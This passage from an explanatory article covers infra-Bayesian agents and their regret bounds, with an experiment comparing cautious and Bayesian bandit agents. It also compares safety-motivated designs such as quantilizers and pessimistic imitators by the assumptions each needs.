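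An agent of this kind can still give its hypotheses ordinary weights and learn from evidence, but it can't discard the outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose the agent has two models of a plan's payoff, and both give heads a probability of one half. Under model A, the plan pays 0 after heads and 1 after tails, so it is worth 0.5. Under model B, it pays 0.4 after heads and 0 after tails, so it is worth 0.2. Before the flip, B is the worst case. If the coin lands heads and the agent ignores tails, A becomes the worst case, and the agent may abandon a plan that it had good reason to choose. The infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps the 0.5 that tails contributed to the plan's value under A as a constant, so B remains the worst case.

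### What the regret bounds guarantee

For these agents, regret measures how far the total reward falls short of what a true hypothesis guarantees. Over *T* rounds, with a true hypothesis *M*, it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}=T\,\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]$$

and the bounds hold for every environment that obeys *M*, even one that changes its behaviour in response to the agent. Several hypotheses can be true at once. If one says that an arm pays at least 0.4 and another that it pays at least 0.6, an agent with low regret must eventually average about 0.6. It need not do any better, even if the arm really pays 0.9, unless some hypothesis in the class captures this.

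In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) treats the problem as a game in which the agent picks an arm and an adversary picks a distribution from the set allowed for that arm. For hypotheses with a linear structure, regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round tends to zero. Appel and Kosoy improve the bound's dependence on the dimension *Z* of the hypothesis class from *Z*² to *Z*, which makes the bound 100 times smaller when *Z* is 100.

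The forecaster works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis bets against the market's forecast when the two disagree, and the forecasts are set so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A true hypothesis would profit steadily from bad forecasts, but the total wealth is fixed, so the forecasts must come to agree with it. With *N* hypotheses, the total squared error relative to a true one is at most ln(2*N*/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 hypotheses and 99 per cent confidence, this bound is 12.2, however many rounds there are.

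However, a forecast can agree with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. If the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7 and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market's forecast of reward is too high.

They also study problems with several steps, where the agent plays *T* episodes of *H* steps each, with *S* states and *A* actions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bound on regret is

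$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

With 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, the bound is about 447√*T*. If an episode is worth at most 1, the bound guarantees nothing until about 200,000 episodes, and it limits the average loss to 0.1 only after about 20 million. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

Some classes of partial hypotheses cannot be learned well. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as a mistake if none of its labels is right or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. Depending on the hypothesis class, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over *N* rounds is constant, grows as √*N*, or grows as *N*, up to logarithmic factors. In the last case, even the best learner may keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

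These bounds also don't rule out disasters while the agent learns. Appel and Kosoy's agent starts afresh in each episode, so an error in one cannot reduce what is possible in the next. Low regret over millions of episodes doesn't guarantee safety where a single episode can destroy the agent or the people around it.

### When worst-case reasoning is too cautious

Aryal and colleagues built a small infra-Bayesian agent and measured what it loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also sometimes gives −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents do, and some assign the wrong one.

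| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 99% are risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, believes 1% are risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, believes 1% are risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The reported losses over 100 rounds match a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. In a risky world, each pull of the trap is worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 on average, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. Once the infra-Bayesian agent has learned which arm normally gives the higher reward, it permanently stops pulling that arm. This gains 9.6 per round in a risky world and loses 0.4 in a safe one, so it raises the average reward only if more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky.

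In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 39 higher than that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior. Catastrophes in 1.5 per cent of runs raised the Bayesian agent's regret by an average of about 15 per run, so caution added more than twice as much regret as it prevented. The infra-Bayesian agent is the better choice only when the designers' estimate of the danger may be badly wrong. Aryal and colleagues note that their agent handles only small problems in which the state does not change, and that its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

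The rule can also become useless if exceptions might occur anywhere. Suppose an agent can do nothing and get 0, or do a job that normally pays 0.5. Its hypothesis says that on each occasion, with a probability of up to ε, anything may happen, including a loss of 100. The guaranteed value of the job is

$$0.5\,(1-\varepsilon)-100\,\varepsilon$$

At ε = 0.1 per cent this value is 0.40 and the agent does the job, but at 1 per cent it is −0.505 and the agent does nothing. If the hypothesis places no limit on ε, every job looks as bad as possible. Worst-case reasoning therefore works best when the agent can tell where the exceptions might be and has good alternatives elsewhere. Cohen and Hutter mention a 2003 experiment in which always assuming the worst did more harm than good. Their own agent is less extreme, because it plans for the worst only among its more likely hypotheses.

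### What must still be exactly true

All these designs allow the designers to be ignorant of something, but they differ in what they still have to get right:

| Design | What the guarantee requires | What the designers need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | the base distribution's expected harm is small compared with *q* | which actions are harmful |
| Closeness to an ordinary imitator | the imitator rules out whatever the trusted person would never do | which of these actions are harmful |
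| Closeness to a pessimistic imitator | the trusted person's policy is in the hypothesis class | which of these actions are harmful |
| Pessimist with a mentor | the true environment and the mentor's policy are in their hypothesis classes | which new events would be disasters |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | some partial description in the class is always true | what happens in the part left open |

The quantilizer depends least on its assumptions being exactly true. If the base distribution is twice as harmful as the designers thought, the limit on the quantilizer's harm also doubles. The designers don't need to describe the exception region. But the limit is based on the distribution the quantilizer actually samples from. If designers replace the trusted person with an imitator that opens the bad door once in 1,000 times, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may open it 10 per cent of the time, even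 though the person never would.

The pessimistic imitator and the pessimist with a mentor again rely on the assumption that the learning problem is realizable. The imitator needs this assumption only for the trusted person, which is a weaker requirement if people are computable and the rest of the world is not. The pessimist needs it for the whole environment, including any uncomputable device.

Infra-Bayesianism assumes much less about the world, since a hypothesis can leave the device out. But what the hypothesis does describe must hold without exception. Someone also has to choose the right boundary between what it describes and what it leaves out, or the hypothesis class must be rich enough to include a hypothesis with that boundary. Like the coarsened posteriors that tolerate slightly corrupted data, infra-Bayesian hypotheses can be made to allow for small errors. Appel and Kosoy do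 this by slightly widening each hypothesis's set of distributions, so that the hypothesis still counts as true when the world is only close to it. The wider the set, the less reward the hypothesis can guarantee, and a set wide enough to cover any failure at any moment gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.
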